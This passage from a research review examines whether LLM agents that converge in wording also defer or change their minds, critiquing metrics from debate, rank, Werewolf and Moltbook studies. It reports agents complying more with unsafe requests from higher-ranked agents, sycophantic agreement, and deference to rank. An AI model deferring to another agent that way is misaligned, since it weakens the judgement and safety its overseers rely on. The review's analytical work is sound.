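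Instructions also change the baseline, as the experiments with personas and short descriptions show. The models in these studies range from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, and newer ones may behave differently. The company in the migration example would therefore need to measure how much its own reviewer normally echoes a planner, under the instructions it uses, before calling any echo unusual. It would need to measure again whenever it changed the model or the instructions.

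## When two different models talk, which one moves?

If the planner and the reviewer run on different models, either could abandon its own writing habits. To tell which one moved, an observer needs to know how each would have written without the other. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, estimated this by having each model talk to a copy of itself (self-play), then comparing those conversations with the ones it had with other models (mixed-play).

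### The self-play baseline

Ko and Geiping ran 20-turn debates on 20 topics, such as zoos, school uniforms and the death penalty. Each debate opened with a neutral remark. The instructions told one agent that it believed a statement in favour, and the other that it believed a statement against. Seven models took part in the mixed-play debates, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o mini and Grok 4.1.

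The researchers converted each message into a sentence embedding of 384 numbers, which they treated as a point in space. They subtracted the average embedding for the topic so that two messages wouldn't count as similar just because both were about zoos. Then they compared the points where conversations ended.

In self-play, the debates began similarly but diverged depending on the model. Copies of GPT-4o mini ended up praising each other's commitment, copies of Claude Haiku commented on the pattern their conversation had fallen into, and copies of Nvidia's Nemotron repeated slogans. Ko and Geiping call these end states attractors, a mathematical term for states that a system tends to settle into from different starting points. Conversations also diverged by model when neither agent had a side to defend, and repeated runs of selected debates ended similarly.

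Different models' final messages overlap more than the paper's main statistic suggests. That statistic divides the average squared distance between two models' final messages by the spread of one model's own messages, and Ko and Geiping treat any value above 1 as a sign of separation. But the distance includes the spread of both models, so two models with identical habits would score about 2. A more informative test checks whether a model's final messages are closer to each other than to those of other models. On a scale from −1 to 1, the result was 0.07, which means the models differ only weakly. Grouping the messages by topic instead gave −0.03.

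### Contraction, pull, dominance and drift

Let *a* and *b* be the points where models A and B end in self-play on some topic, and *a′* and *b′* the points where they end when they debate that topic with each other. Pair contraction is the share of the distance between them that disappears:

contraction = 1 − ‖a′ − b′‖ / ‖a − b‖

The double bars stand for length. A contraction of 100% would mean the two final messages had the same embedding, and a negative value means the models ended further apart than in self-play.

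Contraction doesn't show who moved. For that, Ko and Geiping draw a line from A's self-play endpoint to B's and measure how far along it A travelled, which they call partnerward pull:

pull on A = (a′ − a) · (b − a) / ‖b − a‖²

The dot means multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results. The pull on A is 0 if A stayed level with its own endpoint and 1 if it moved level with B's. A's dominance over B is the pull on B minus the pull on A.

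A model can also leave the line. Off-axis drift measures how far it moved at right angles to the line, relative to the line's length:

drift of A = ‖(a′ − a) − (pull on A) × (b − a)‖ / ‖b − a‖

Here is an invented example with two dimensions instead of 384.

| | Planner | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play endpoint | (0, 0) | (10, 0) |
| Mixed-play endpoint | (1, 4) | (4, 8) |
| Pull | 0.1 | 0.6 |
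| Drift | 0.4 | 0.8 |

The distance between the planner and the reviewer falls from 10 to 5, a contraction of 50%. The planner's dominance is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, because the reviewer moved much further toward the planner than the planner moved toward the reviewer. But the reviewer moved six units toward the planner and eight sideways, so "the reviewer became more like the planner" describes less than half of its change.

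### Which models moved

Across 17 pairings, the average contraction was 23.6%. The pairing of Grok and Qwen appears twice, once in each order, with similar results, so there are 16 distinct pairs. The table shows some of them.

| Pair | Contraction | Model that moved less toward the other | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano | 68.0% | GPT-4o mini | 0.36 |
| GPT-4o mini and Gemini Flash | 52.7% | GPT-4o mini | 0.25 |
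| Gemini Flash and Claude Haiku | 36.6% | Claude Haiku | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku | 32.2% | Claude Haiku | 0.51 |
| Qwen 3.5 and Claude Haiku | 26.9% | Unclear | 0.04 |
| Nemotron and Claude Haiku | 4.0% | Claude Haiku | 0.54 |
| Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash | −1.3% | Gemini Flash | 0.33 |

Claude Haiku moved least, with an average pull of 0.266, and clearly dominated four of its five partners. GPT-4.1 nano had the highest pull, 0.665, but its only partner was GPT-4o mini, another OpenAI model. These data don't show whether it would move as much toward Claude or Grok.

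Nemotron's debates with Claude show why dominance and contraction need separate measures. Nemotron moved much further along the line than Claude, but the two ended up hardly any closer. Both also moved off the line, apparently in different directions, which kept them apart.

Drift averaged 0.82, so models typically moved further off the line than along it. Much of this is probably ordinary variation. Only one of the 384 dimensions points toward the partner, so nearly all random variation between messages counts as drift. Ko and Geiping estimated this effect by replacing each mixed-play endpoint with the same model's self-play endpoint on another topic. Drift then averaged 0.75, which leaves only about 0.07 to attribute to the partner. The partner's effect could be somewhat larger, because messages on different topics may vary more than repeated messages on one topic.

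Chance can also produce pull, and Ko and Geiping did not estimate how much. Suppose two models' final messages scatter randomly around the same point, with the same spread. If one model's self-play message happens to land far from that point, its next message will probably land closer to it, and therefore closer to the other model. Each model would show an average pull of about 0.5, even though neither had influenced the other.

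This bias is larger for models whose messages vary more, and it makes their steadier partners look dominant. GPT-4.1 nano's self-play endpoints varied more than twice as much across topics as GPT-4o mini's, so chance may explain some of GPT-4.1 nano's apparent malleability. Chance is less likely to explain why Claude Haiku dominated GPT-4o mini and Gemini Flash, because Claude's endpoints varied more than theirs. Contraction has no such upward bias, so GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-4o mini do seem to have grown closer.

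The results also depend on the order of averaging. Ko and Geiping calculated every score topic by topic and then took the mean. When they instead averaged each model's endpoints over all topics first, the mean contraction rose to 44.0%, and the dominant model changed in seven of the 17 pairings. They prefer the topic-by-topic scores because averaging first hides differences between individual messages. But averaging first also removes some of the random variation that inflates pull, so the topic-by-topic scores are not clearly the better guide to which model leads.

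The choice of embedding mattered less. With a different embedding model of 768 dimensions, the pair that contracted most was again GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-4o mini, and the one that contracted least was again Grok and Gemini Flash. But both embeddings combine subject, tone and phrasing into one point, so we can't tell from a pull of 0.5 which of them changed.

### Which habits spread

To find out how the models' messages changed, Ko and Geiping had another language model, GPT-OSS-20B, score every message for traits such as flattery, agreement and comments on the conversation itself. In self-play, Claude Haiku scored 0.33 for comments on the conversation, on a scale from 0 to 1, while the other models scored about 0.12 or less. When other models debated Claude, their scores for this trait rose by an average of 0.15 above their self-play level. Flattery spread from other models, increasing by 0.12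 when the partner was Gemini Flash Lite, 0.10 when it was Qwen and 0.08 when it was GPT-4o mini.

Some of this may be a natural response rather than a habit copied from the other model. In a debate about banning cell phones in schools, Claude asked whether the two agents had tested their consensus or were just reinforcing it. Gemini called this "a critical metacognitive insight". Almost any relevant answer to a remark about the conversation will also be about the conversation. Formatting is better evidence of copying, because no question has to be answered in bold type. In the pairs the paper illustrates, Claude's partners used more bold type than in self-play, more often mentioned being an AI, and more often wrote as if the conversation were ending.

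The trait scores also show that deference would be hard to infer from behaviour like this. Claude's partners made more concessions than they did in self-play, which could suggest deference, but their overall agreement scores fell slightly because most models agree even more readily with a copy of themselves than with Claude.

All these results come from debates with no task to complete. Agreement rose from 0.28 in the opening turns to 0.69 in the last few, while rebuttals and hedging became rare. By then, the judge classed about half of what GPT-4o mini wrote as social or transitional remarks with no argument in them. Because pull and contraction use only the final message, they partly compare how models behave after they have run out of things to say. A planner and a reviewer working on a database migration would probably stop sooner or still be discussing the migration at the end.

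### Similar text, different positions

Ko and Geiping also tracked the agents' stated beliefs by having each agent rate six statements about the topic after every turn, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Gemini, GPT and Qwen tended to move toward neutral whichever side they had started on. GPT agents told to oppose a statement sometimes came to support it. Grok held a strong position throughout.

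Grok is the clearest case of a model whose text shifted without its position changing. Its average pull was 0.517, so its messages moved about halfway toward the points where its partners ended in self-play, but its ratings did not change. In a two-dimensional plot, the messages of supporters and opponents in Grok's debates also ended close together, although their positions remained apart. For Gemini and GPT, similar text went with softer positions. An observer who saw only the embeddings could not tell these cases apart.

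The evidence for this split is weaker than it appears. The observation about the plot appears in a footnote, and a two-dimensional plot discards most of the information in the embeddings. In all 384 dimensions, Grok and its partners barely grew closer, with contractions between −1.3% and 11.7%. Grok's self-play messages also varied a lot, so its pull may be overstated. The case shows that a model can change how it writes without changing its position, but it doesn't show that Grok came to sound just like an opponent it still disagreed with.

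The agents' wording also converged more than their meaning did. Ko and Geiping measured how much of each message's word sequence reappeared in the next one, with gaps allowed. For GPT, Gemini and Nemotron, this overlap rose over the debate and levelled off between 0.67 and 0.85, while for Grok and Claude it rose from about 0.13 to 0.2. Vocabulary became less varied. But similarity in meaning, measured with embeddings, stayed flat or fell in several cases. This may be partly because messages on a single topic start out close in meaning, which leaves little room for an increase.

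A model's stated position may not match its internal state, as Ni and Zou's results suggested. In *Seeing the Forest for the Trees*, Simhi, Nikankin and colleagues (2026) gave two copies of a model opposing views on a subjective decision and let them talk for ten rounds. They trained a simple classifier to detect agreement in the model's internal activations. When an agent changed its mind, it announced its agreement before the classifier's output had fully shifted. The classifier was trained only on turns before any change of opinion, so it may be less reliable on the turns just after one. Its output also changed direction on more than half of the turns in single conversations, and only averages over many conversations showed a clear pattern.

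At least three things can move separately in these conversations: an agent's text, the position it states, and the internal state behind that position. Pull and contraction measure the text.

### The "spiritual bliss" conversations

Two agents can also converge completely without either one leading. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's behaviour and safety tests, describes such conversations. Researchers connected two copies of the model and told them little more than that they were free to do as they liked. In 90–100% of conversations, the copies soon began discussing consciousness and their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and most conversations had reached the topic of cosmic unity by the thirtieth turn. In one transcript, the copies exchange "Namaste", then stage directions for silence.

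Across 200 conversations of 30 turns, the word "consciousness" appeared in every one, on average 96 times. One conversation contained 2,725 spiral emoji.

These endings would score near the maximum on any measure of similarity, but neither copy had persuaded the other, because they had the same tendencies from the start. The model can also reach this state without a second copy. In automated safety tests, where it had a task or role and faced an auditor, about 13% of conversations did so within 50 turns.

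Conversation still played a part, since each copy seems to have built on the other's enthusiasm. When Anthropic let the copies end the conversation at any time, they did so after about seven turns, usually before anything mystical happened. This points to a weakness in the self-play baseline, which shows how a model writes when a copy of itself keeps encouraging its habits, rather than how it writes without influence. A partner that simply didn't encourage those habits could change where the model ended up, and some of that change might be counted as pull.

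Different models can share a tendency too. Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, ran open-ended self-play conversations of 60 messages with seven models. Qwen3 235B, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash all settled into meditative or symbolic language in the first half. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly did not. If Gemini and Qwen talked to each other and ended in the same meditative style, an observer might conclude that one had influenced the other, unless self-play runs showed that both models adopt that style anyway. Pull would be of little use in this case because it divides by the distance between the two self-play endpoints, and when that distance is small, trivial differences produce huge scores.

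The result for Claude Sonnet 4.5 conflicts with the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), in which Anthropic reports that the bliss pattern appeared in 32% of Claude Opus 4.1's conversations and in none from the 4.5 generation onward. The two teams were probably counting different things. Anthropic describes long runs of capitalised affirmations, infinity symbols and celebratory emoji, whereas Lopez-Sola and colleagues had a model judge whether a conversation had become meditative or symbolic, which is a looser test. Their opening instructions may also have differed enough to affect the results.

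Newer Claude models have their own end states. By Anthropic's count, 57% of Opus 4.6's conversations shrank to exchanges of single emoji, and 55% of Mythos Preview's ended in circular discussion of why the conversation wouldn't end. An observer studying seven models would therefore need seven sets of self-play conversations to interpret the 21 possible pairings. Each new version of a model would require another self-play set and new conversations with the other six models.

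## Do agents that defer or are persuaded converge more?

In Ko and Geiping's debates, Grok's messages became more like its partners' while its stated position stayed the same, so convergence in wording doesn't always mean that an agent has been persuaded. Still, agents that give way may, on average, pick up more of their partner's language than agents that don't. If so, convergence would be some evidence that an agent had given way. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025), a study of undue agreement in debates between agents, already assumes such a link by counting the adoption of a peer's phrasing as a form of sycophancy.

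Testing this requires measuring both how an agent writes and what it decides in each conversation. Most studies have measured only one.

### Principals, teachers and other unequal pairs

Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, made both, though in separate conversations. They used 14 pairs of roles in which one person outranks the other, such as principal and teacher, Justice and lawyer, or head chef and sous chef. Each agent also received a short description of a person in its role, such as a history teacher who sympathises with the Whig party. Human judges saw a difference in rank in 96.5% of a sample of these pairs. The study covered six models, and both agents in a conversation ran on the same model.

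To measure convergence, the researchers generated 1,270 conversations of up to 15 turns. In one, a principal and a teacher designed a course module together. The researchers counted words in the eight classes of function words that Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues had used to study lawyers and Wikipedia editors. They also had principals talk to principals and teachers to teachers, to see how often each role uses each class with others in the same role.

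Other conversations tested persuasion. One agent argued for something the other opposed, such as spending more of a university's budget on exoplanet research, and the researchers varied which agent had the higher rank. GPT-5 read each conversation and judged whether the argument had convinced the second agent. In a third set, one agent asked the other for something it should refuse to provide. Human annotators agreed with GPT-5's judgements about four times in five.

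In all six models, higher-ranking agents persuaded their partners more often than lower-ranking agents did. With Qwen 2.5 7B, for example, they succeeded in 30.9% of conversations, compared with 25.0% for lower-ranking agents. Agents also complied with unsafe requests more often when the request came from a superior, by 2.0 to 3.7 percentage points. Both conditions of the persuasion test used the same opening arguments, so the gap in persuasion looks like deference, but a "principal" may have argued differently from a "teacher" in later turns. GPT-5 judged persuasion from the conversation alone, and what the second agent said there might not match its position when asked separately.

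### What the 0-to-8 score measures

Vijjini and colleagues count an agent as coordinating on a marker if the agent's rate of using it in the mixed conversation is closer to the usual rate for its partner's role than to the usual rate for its own. An agent's score is the number of markers, out of eight, on which it coordinates.

In their example, pronouns make up 1% of a principal's words when talking to another principal and 4% of a teacher's words when talking to another teacher. The midpoint is 2.5%, so the principal coordinates by going above 2.5% and the teacher by going below it. The table applies this rule to some invented outcomes.

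| Outcome | Principal's rate | Teacher's rate | Who coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither adapts | 1% | 4% | Neither |
| Both move toward the middle | 2% | 3% | Neither |
| Both end at the same rate | 3% | 3% | Principal only |
| They swap styles | 4% | 1% | Both |

Under this definition, both agents can coordinate on the same marker only if the agent that used it less ends up using it more than the other. The principal, for example, would have to end up using more pronouns than the teacher. Two agents that only grow more alike may not count as coordinating at all.

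The definition also makes the scores of the GPT models hard to interpret, because they fit both no convergence and complete convergence. GPT-4.1 agents scored 4.0 in the lower-ranking role and 3.9 in the higher-ranking one, and GPT-5 agents scored 4.2 and 4.0. If rank made no difference to style, the usual rates for the two roles would differ only by chance. An agent's rate would then be closer to the usual rate for its partner's role half the time, for a score of 4. Agents that met exactly halfway between the two usual rates would also score about 4, because small fluctuations would put them on either side of the midpoint.

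Vijjini and colleagues suggest that the GPT models coordinate less because their training makes them concise and neutral. The set-up may also have contributed, since they ran the GPT models in a different simulator from the open models, with a limit of 128 tokens per message. Short messages make word rates noisy, which pushes the score toward 4.

The four open models have the opposite problem, with scores that are too high. Qwen agents scored 7.1 and 7.0, a total of 14.1. If the two agents never passed each other, at most one could coordinate on each marker, so their scores could total no more than 8. The Qwen agents must therefore have swapped styles on at least six of the eight markers, on average. For the other open models, the minimum is between 4.6 and 5.8 markers. It is hard to see why two copies of one model would swap styles so often.

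The researchers may have calculated the score differently. Elsewhere, the paper defines coordination as being closer to the partner's usage than to one's own, without mentioning the partner's usual style among equals. If "usage" means the partner's rate in the same conversation, both agents can coordinate by settling on similar rates between their usual ones. Agents could then easily score high without influencing each other, because two copies of one model working on the same task will probably write more like each other than like copies working on another task. A third definition, which the researchers included in some agents' instructions, compares an agent's average style with its style toward equals and toward people of another rank. It is unclear from the paper which definition produced the numbers.

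GPT-5 agents also scored lower when the researchers asked for a high degree of coordination (4.4 and 3.8) than when they asked for none (4.8 and 4.9). Agents may have as little control over their function words as people do, but this result is no evidence that the score measures what its name suggests.

### Coordination and persuasion across six models

If deference makes agents converge, models that defer more to rank should show a larger difference between how much lower-ranking and higher-ranking agents coordinate. The last column of the table shows how much more often higher-ranking agents persuaded their partners than lower-ranking agents did, in percentage points.

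| Model | Coordination, lower rank | Coordination, higher rank | Difference | Persuasion gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.1 | 6.7 | 0.4 | 6.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.1 | 7.0 | 0.1 | 5.9 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 6.6 | 6.0 | 0.6 | 6.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.1 | 6.4 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 0.1 | 3.7 |
| GPT-5 | 4.2 | 4.0 | 0.2 | 2.5 |

Across the six models, the difference in coordination and the persuasion gap are almost uncorrelated (−0.12). Llama 70B has the largest difference in coordination and the smallest persuasion gap, while Qwen has almost no difference in coordination and one of the largest persuasion gaps. None of the differences in coordination was statistically significant, so lower-ranking agents may not have coordinated more than higher-ranking ones.

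The persuasion figures are also inconsistent. A more detailed table in the paper lists Llama 70B's gap as 5.2 to 5.6 points, depending on the turn, and GPT-4.1's as 5.9 to 6.4. With that table's figures for turn 15, the correlation becomes 0.26. With only six models, a correlation would have to exceed 0.81 to be statistically significant, so neither correlation is much evidence for or against a link.

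An observer such as the company in the migration example wants to know whether its reviewer sounds more like the planner when it gives way than when it doesn't. Even a strong correlation across models would not answer this, because a model could be unusually deferential and unusually imitative overall without imitating more in the conversations where it defers.

Between turn 5 and turn 15, the coordination score of lower-ranking Llama 8B agents rose from 6.7 to 7.1, while the share of conversations in which a lower-ranking persuader succeeded fell from 20.5% to 18.9%. Part of the rise in the score may occur because more text makes the word rates more precise.

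Rank did affect the GPT models' use of pronouns. Lower-ranking GPT-4.1 agents used words such as "I" and "my" more than higher-ranking ones (2.3% of words compared with 1.7%), and words such as "we" and "our" less (2.9% compared with 3.7%). Studies of people have found the same pattern. The difference was clearest in GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, the two models whose coordination scores were at chance. An agent's pronouns might therefore be a better guide to its rank than its coordination score. But pronouns wouldn't show influence either, since a model told to play a principal may simply write as principals do.

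### Changing the wording and replaying the game

Correlations between wording and decisions are hard to interpret because a persuasive message usually differs from an unpersuasive one in content as well as style. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* by rewriting messages and replaying the conversation from the same point.

Their agents played Werewolf, a game in which two of seven players are secretly werewolves and the others try to identify them. The players talk each day and then vote on whom to remove. They also rate one another's reliability from 1 to 10. The software first records what a player wants to communicate, such as a recommendation that player 2 vote against player 1, and then turns it into a sentence. The researchers could therefore rewrite the sentence and check automatically that it kept the recommendation and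 the reasons for it.

The researchers saved 30 games at the start of each day. In some replays, they rewrote one player's messages in simpler language, in richer language, or as a neutral paraphrase. In others, they changed how polite the player was. They ran 4,335 replays, including controls with no rewriting.

When the researchers replayed a day without changing a word, 14% to 16% of the votes still came out differently, because the model does not always give the same answer to the same input. Without these controls, anyone who compared a single rewritten game with the original would probably have attributed such changes to the new wording.

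Neither kind of rewriting affected trust. For simpler and richer language, the researchers could rule out an effect of more than about 0.03 points on the 10-point scale. Both changed about four percentage points more votes than the neutral paraphrase, but this difference was no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. In a pilot, two human judges could tell the simple and rich versions apart every time, so the rewriting was probably noticeable.

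In one politeness condition, the player was polite to players it trusted and blunt to the rest, and in another it did the reverse. These conditions come closest to accommodation, because the speaker adjusted its style to each listener. Neither had a detectable effect on votes or trust.

Replays like these are stronger evidence than a correlation because the listeners have the same roles, memories and evidence in every version. If their decisions differ by more than the controls do, the wording must be the reason. But the researchers never made one player sound more like another, so they did not test convergence. They tested whether a speaker's style affects a listener's decision, whereas an observer needs to know whether that decision affects the listener's own style. A reviewer might ignore the planner's style when judging the plan and still pick up the planner's phrases after accepting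 its argument.

All the players used one DeepSeek model, so other models might react differently.

### Which changes of answer count as persuasion?

To test whether persuaded agents converge, we first need to identify which agents were persuaded. Hao and colleagues did this for multiple-choice questions by having each agent reconsider its first answer separately under three conditions: alone, after seeing only its peers' answers, and after seeing their answers and reasoning. The table shows how GPT-4o agents responded in 5,200 cases where the group had disagreed.

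| What the agent did | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Changed its answer when reconsidering alone | 37.0% |
| Kept its answer alone, but adopted a peer's after seeing only the answers | 18.5% |
| Kept its answer in both situations, but adopted a peer's after reading the reasoning | 9.4% |
| Kept its answer in all three | 32.4% |
| Some other pattern | 2.8% |

Hao and colleagues call the second row strict conformity. These agents adopted an answer without seeing any reasons for it. That may be deference, but it can also be sensible, since a peer's answer is some evidence. In 349 of the 960 cases the agent corrected a mistake, in 295 it introduced one, and in 316 it replaced one wrong answer with another.

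The third row is closest to persuasion, because these agents changed their answers only when they could read the reasoning. The changes did not improve their accuracy, since 146 of the 487 cases went from wrong to right and 166 from right to wrong.

Some cases in both rows probably reflect instability instead of influence. On a second set of questions, identical requests produced different answers 22% of the time, so an agent that kept its answer when alone might have changed it if asked again. The wording of the request also mattered. On the same questions, agents changed 8.8% of their answers when told to answer again and 16.7% when told to reconsider.

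Batra and colleagues found a similar problem with agreement across a whole group. When most agents began with the same wrong answer, debate ended with everyone agreeing on it 76% of the time for both Qwen and Llama. Without communication, all the agents still ended up with that answer 54% of the time for Qwen and 43% for Llama.

Hao and colleagues' categories would suit a study of convergence, although their study did not measure wording. Agents that would have changed their answer anyway might repeat as many of their peers' phrases as agents that changed only after reading the reasoning. In that case, the repetition would not be a sign of persuasion, even if both groups repeated more of their peers' phrases than agents that never changed their answer.

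### Agreement that comes from the model

Agents can also reach agreement because of a general tendency in the model. In *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026) studied this tendency in networks of 100 agents. An earlier version of the paper called it "agreement drift". The agents debated whether the ship of Theseus is still the same ship after all its parts have been replaced, and held opinions from 0 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). In each exchange, one agent argued its view and the other accepted, rejected or ignored it. Accepting moved the second agent's opinion one point toward the first's, and rejecting moved it one point away.

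Agents running on Llama 3.2 3B drifted toward agreeing that it was the same ship. Even when 70% of them started out strongly disagreeing, most ended up agreeing if they mainly talked to agents from the other group. Agents running on Gemma 3 4B hardly changed their opinions unless the researchers told each one how opinions were distributed among its neighbours. With that information, they changed mostly when their neighbours supported the change.

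The study did not measure language, but if both sides in a Llama debate move toward the same conclusion, their wording may also become more alike, as it can when two models both tend toward meditative language.

*Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (2026) reports that how far agents abandon their assigned stance also depends on the model. The study isolates the effect of discussion by subtracting the change that occurs without it.

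Cau and colleagues inferred opinions in their networks from what the agents accepted and rejected, and did not ask the agents for their opinions separately. Siahkamari, Nguyen and MacNeil (2026) tested whether the two methods agree in *To Manipulate or Not*. They ran 480 debates about the cause of climate change between GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, in every combination. One agent received a position to argue and the other did not. After every round, each agent also rated the original statement from 0 to 6 in a separate call.

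The inferred opinion matched the separate rating only about a third of the time, and the two differed by about 1.4 points on average. Some of the difference comes from the scoring rule, which moves an agent a full point even if it accepts only a detail of the argument. Still, agreement in the conversation can be unreliable evidence of an agent's position.

Two Luna agents ended up 1.26 points closer together on average, probably because the agent given a position to argue returned to Luna's default opinion, rather than through persuasion. That agent accounted for nearly all the movement. It moved 1.2 points toward the view that humans cause climate change, and it moved about as far when its partner was Gemini. Without an assigned position, Luna started at 5.9 out of 6 on that view. An additional instruction to manipulate the other agent had no consistent effect.

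Instructions about tone can also change how much agents seem to agree. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had groups of two or three agents debate 50 questions of opinion. When told to be friendly, agents strongly agreed with the previous argument in 71–96% of replies, depending on the group. When told to be hostile, they did so in 10–19%. A separate model that read only the arguments and replies mostly confirmed these agreement labels. Yet agents kept the same answer from the start to the end of a debate in 92–97% of comparisons.

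Agreement was a better sign of a changed answer when it followed a peer's mild disagreement. Agents that then replied with strong agreement switched their answers in 55–100% of cases, while those that replied with mild disagreement switched in at most 3%. "Agreed" from the reviewer would therefore be stronger evidence of a changed answer if the planner had objected to the reviewer's position than if the exchange had been friendly.

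An agent can also soften its position without changing its answer. After a peer's objection, Qwen3.8-27B's most likely rating of its own earlier statement fell from "completely agree" to "mostly agree" in 46 of 55 cases. A test of persuasion that records only final answers would miss these changes.

### When researchers measure opinion from the wording

The largest study of convergence in agent discussions cannot show whether convergence is associated with persuasion. *Emergent Convergence in Multi-Agent LLM Annotation* (Parfenova, Denzler and Pfeffer, 2025) simulated 7,500 discussions in which groups of two, three or five models chose short labels for the themes of online comments. Each agent proposed a label, read summaries of the others' responses, and revised its label over one to five rounds.

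Word overlap between the labels generally rose over a discussion, but longer discussions did not always end with more overlap. With one set of instructions, pairs of models reached an overlap of 0.77 after one round, 0.51 after two and 0.78 after four, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The study also reports that opinions converged and that some models influenced others more. But it measures "opinion" by reducing the sentence embedding of each message to a single number, and "influence" by how similar a model's message is to another model's previous one. Both measures are therefore calculated from the same text as the overlap. If all three rise together, that may only mean that similar texts score as similar on related measures.

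Another problem is that the label in this task is both the agent's wording and its decision. An agent can hardly accept a label without repeating it, whereas the reviewer can approve the planner's migration plan in its own words.

Two of the discussions show why a baseline matters. In one, all five agents settled on "Challenging Sexist Stereotypes in Media", but two of them had written "Challenging Sexist Stereotypes" before seeing anyone else's label. At least part of the similarity therefore came from how the models would have labelled the comment anyway. In the other, the agents started with five different labels and ended with "Exasperated Urban Compassion Fatigue & Policy Critique", which none of them had proposed at the start. Interaction is a much better explanation for that agreement, although the text doesn't show whether any agent thought the new label was an improvement.

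### The missing comparison

No published study appears to test whether agents converge more in conversations where they defer or change their minds. Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) came close to testing this in *Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue*. They had agents play a buyer and a seller in a dispute over a sports jersey, with 250 conversations for each of four models, and recorded how far the two sides adapted to each other's language and how each dispute ended. Gemini 2.0 Flash agents walked away from 53% of their disputes, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet agents almost never did. But the researchers compared both measures with human disputes, not with each other, so they don't report whether agents that reached a deal had converged more.

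Their transcripts could be used to check this, but a positive result would be ambiguous. An agent can accept a deal without changing its mind, and two agents that have agreed on terms need to use the same words for them.

Researchers have linked other features of language to changes of opinion in the same debate. *Language-Driven Opinion Dynamics in Agent-Based Simulations with LLMs* (2025) examined whether agents changed their opinion after a partner used a logical fallacy. In one scenario, they did so after 45% of the fallacies that Mistral agents used. The same approach would work for testing whether agents that change their opinion also converge more.

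*The AI's Poker Face* (2026) found that a model was almost always sycophantic in spoken conversations with people. This affected how people experienced the conversation but not whether they changed their opinions. An agent's sycophancy and its persuasiveness may therefore be largely unrelated, at least when the listener is a person.

Combining Li and colleagues' replays with a separate measure of opinion would give a much clearer answer for agents. Researchers could save the migration conversation just before the reviewer replies, then change either the planner's title or the quality of its argument while keeping its main phrases the same. They would run each version many times, record whether the reviewer approves the plan, count how many of the planner's phrases appear in the reply, and ask for the reviewer's opinion in a separate call.

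The most useful comparison would be among replies that approve the plan, since approvals and rejections differ in content. If the reviewer used more of the planner's phrases when it approved a bad argument from a "senior architect" than when it approved a good one from a junior colleague, convergence might help to distinguish deference from persuasion. If it used just as many in both cases, the company could not infer from the phrases why the reviewer had approved.

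## Do agents in large online communities change each other's language?

Moltbook is a social network on which only AI agents are supposed to post. It opened in January 2026 and works much like Reddit. Agents post in topic communities, comment on each other's posts, and vote them up or down. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, counted over 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents.

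The experiments with two or three agents could only show what happens during a conversation. On Moltbook, researchers can check whether agents keep using the wording and style they pick up from each other when they write later posts. If they do, members of a community should write more alike the longer they stay.

### What the agents remember and who steers them

Most Moltbook agents run on OpenClaw, a program that starts each agent at intervals to read some of the site and perhaps post, comment or vote, then stops it. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes how people write the files that set each agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. The most important of these files is SOUL.md.

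Owners also intervene directly. Ning Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to estimate how often from the timing of posts. An agent that follows its schedule posts at fairly even intervals, which become less even when its owner tells it to post. Of 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% posted regularly enough to look autonomous, 54.8% were irregular enough to suggest human involvement, and the rest were unclear. Irregular timing can have other causes, such as an agent often finding nothing worth posting about, but irregular agents do seem to have more attentive owners. After a 44-hour shutdown, when owners had to reconnect their agents by hand, 87.7% of the agents that posted in the first six hours were irregular, compared with 36.9% overall.

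Security researchers also found that about 17,000 human accounts were running the 1.5 million agents that Moltbook claimed at the time. Two agents that sound alike may therefore have the same owner.

Owners can change an agent's writing at any point. In *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026) surveyed 53 owners of relatively distinctive agents, 50 of whom had made changes to their agent. One owner they interviewed had widened an agent's subject from food affordability to finance because its replies had become repetitive. Anyone who saw only the posts might have thought other agents caused the change.

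The two main studies of influence on Moltbook disagree about whether its agents have memory. Ming Li, Xirui Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, list memory as a feature that sets Moltbook apart from earlier agent platforms. Daming Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Attraction, Not Adaptation*, write that the agents do not seem to have explicit memory of their own past.

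Both descriptions are partly right, according to *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (Dube, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which inspected OpenClaw and the set-up of one typical agent. The software doesn't automatically save anything from the site, so an agent loses what it reads there when the session ends unless it saves notes in a daily file or a long-term memory file. An agent with permission to edit its own SOUL.md can change itself more deeply, and *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) mentions documented cases of personality drift that began this way.

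### Comparing posts before and after a comment

Ming Li and colleagues tested whether agents move toward the posts they comment on. Their data run from Moltbook's launch to 8 February 2026 and contain about 290,000 posts by 38,830 agents. For each comment, they took the agent's last 20 posts before it and first 20 posts after it. They used sentence embeddings to measure how similar each set was to the post the agent had commented on. This event study compares each agent with itself before and after a comment, so permanent differences between agents cancel out.

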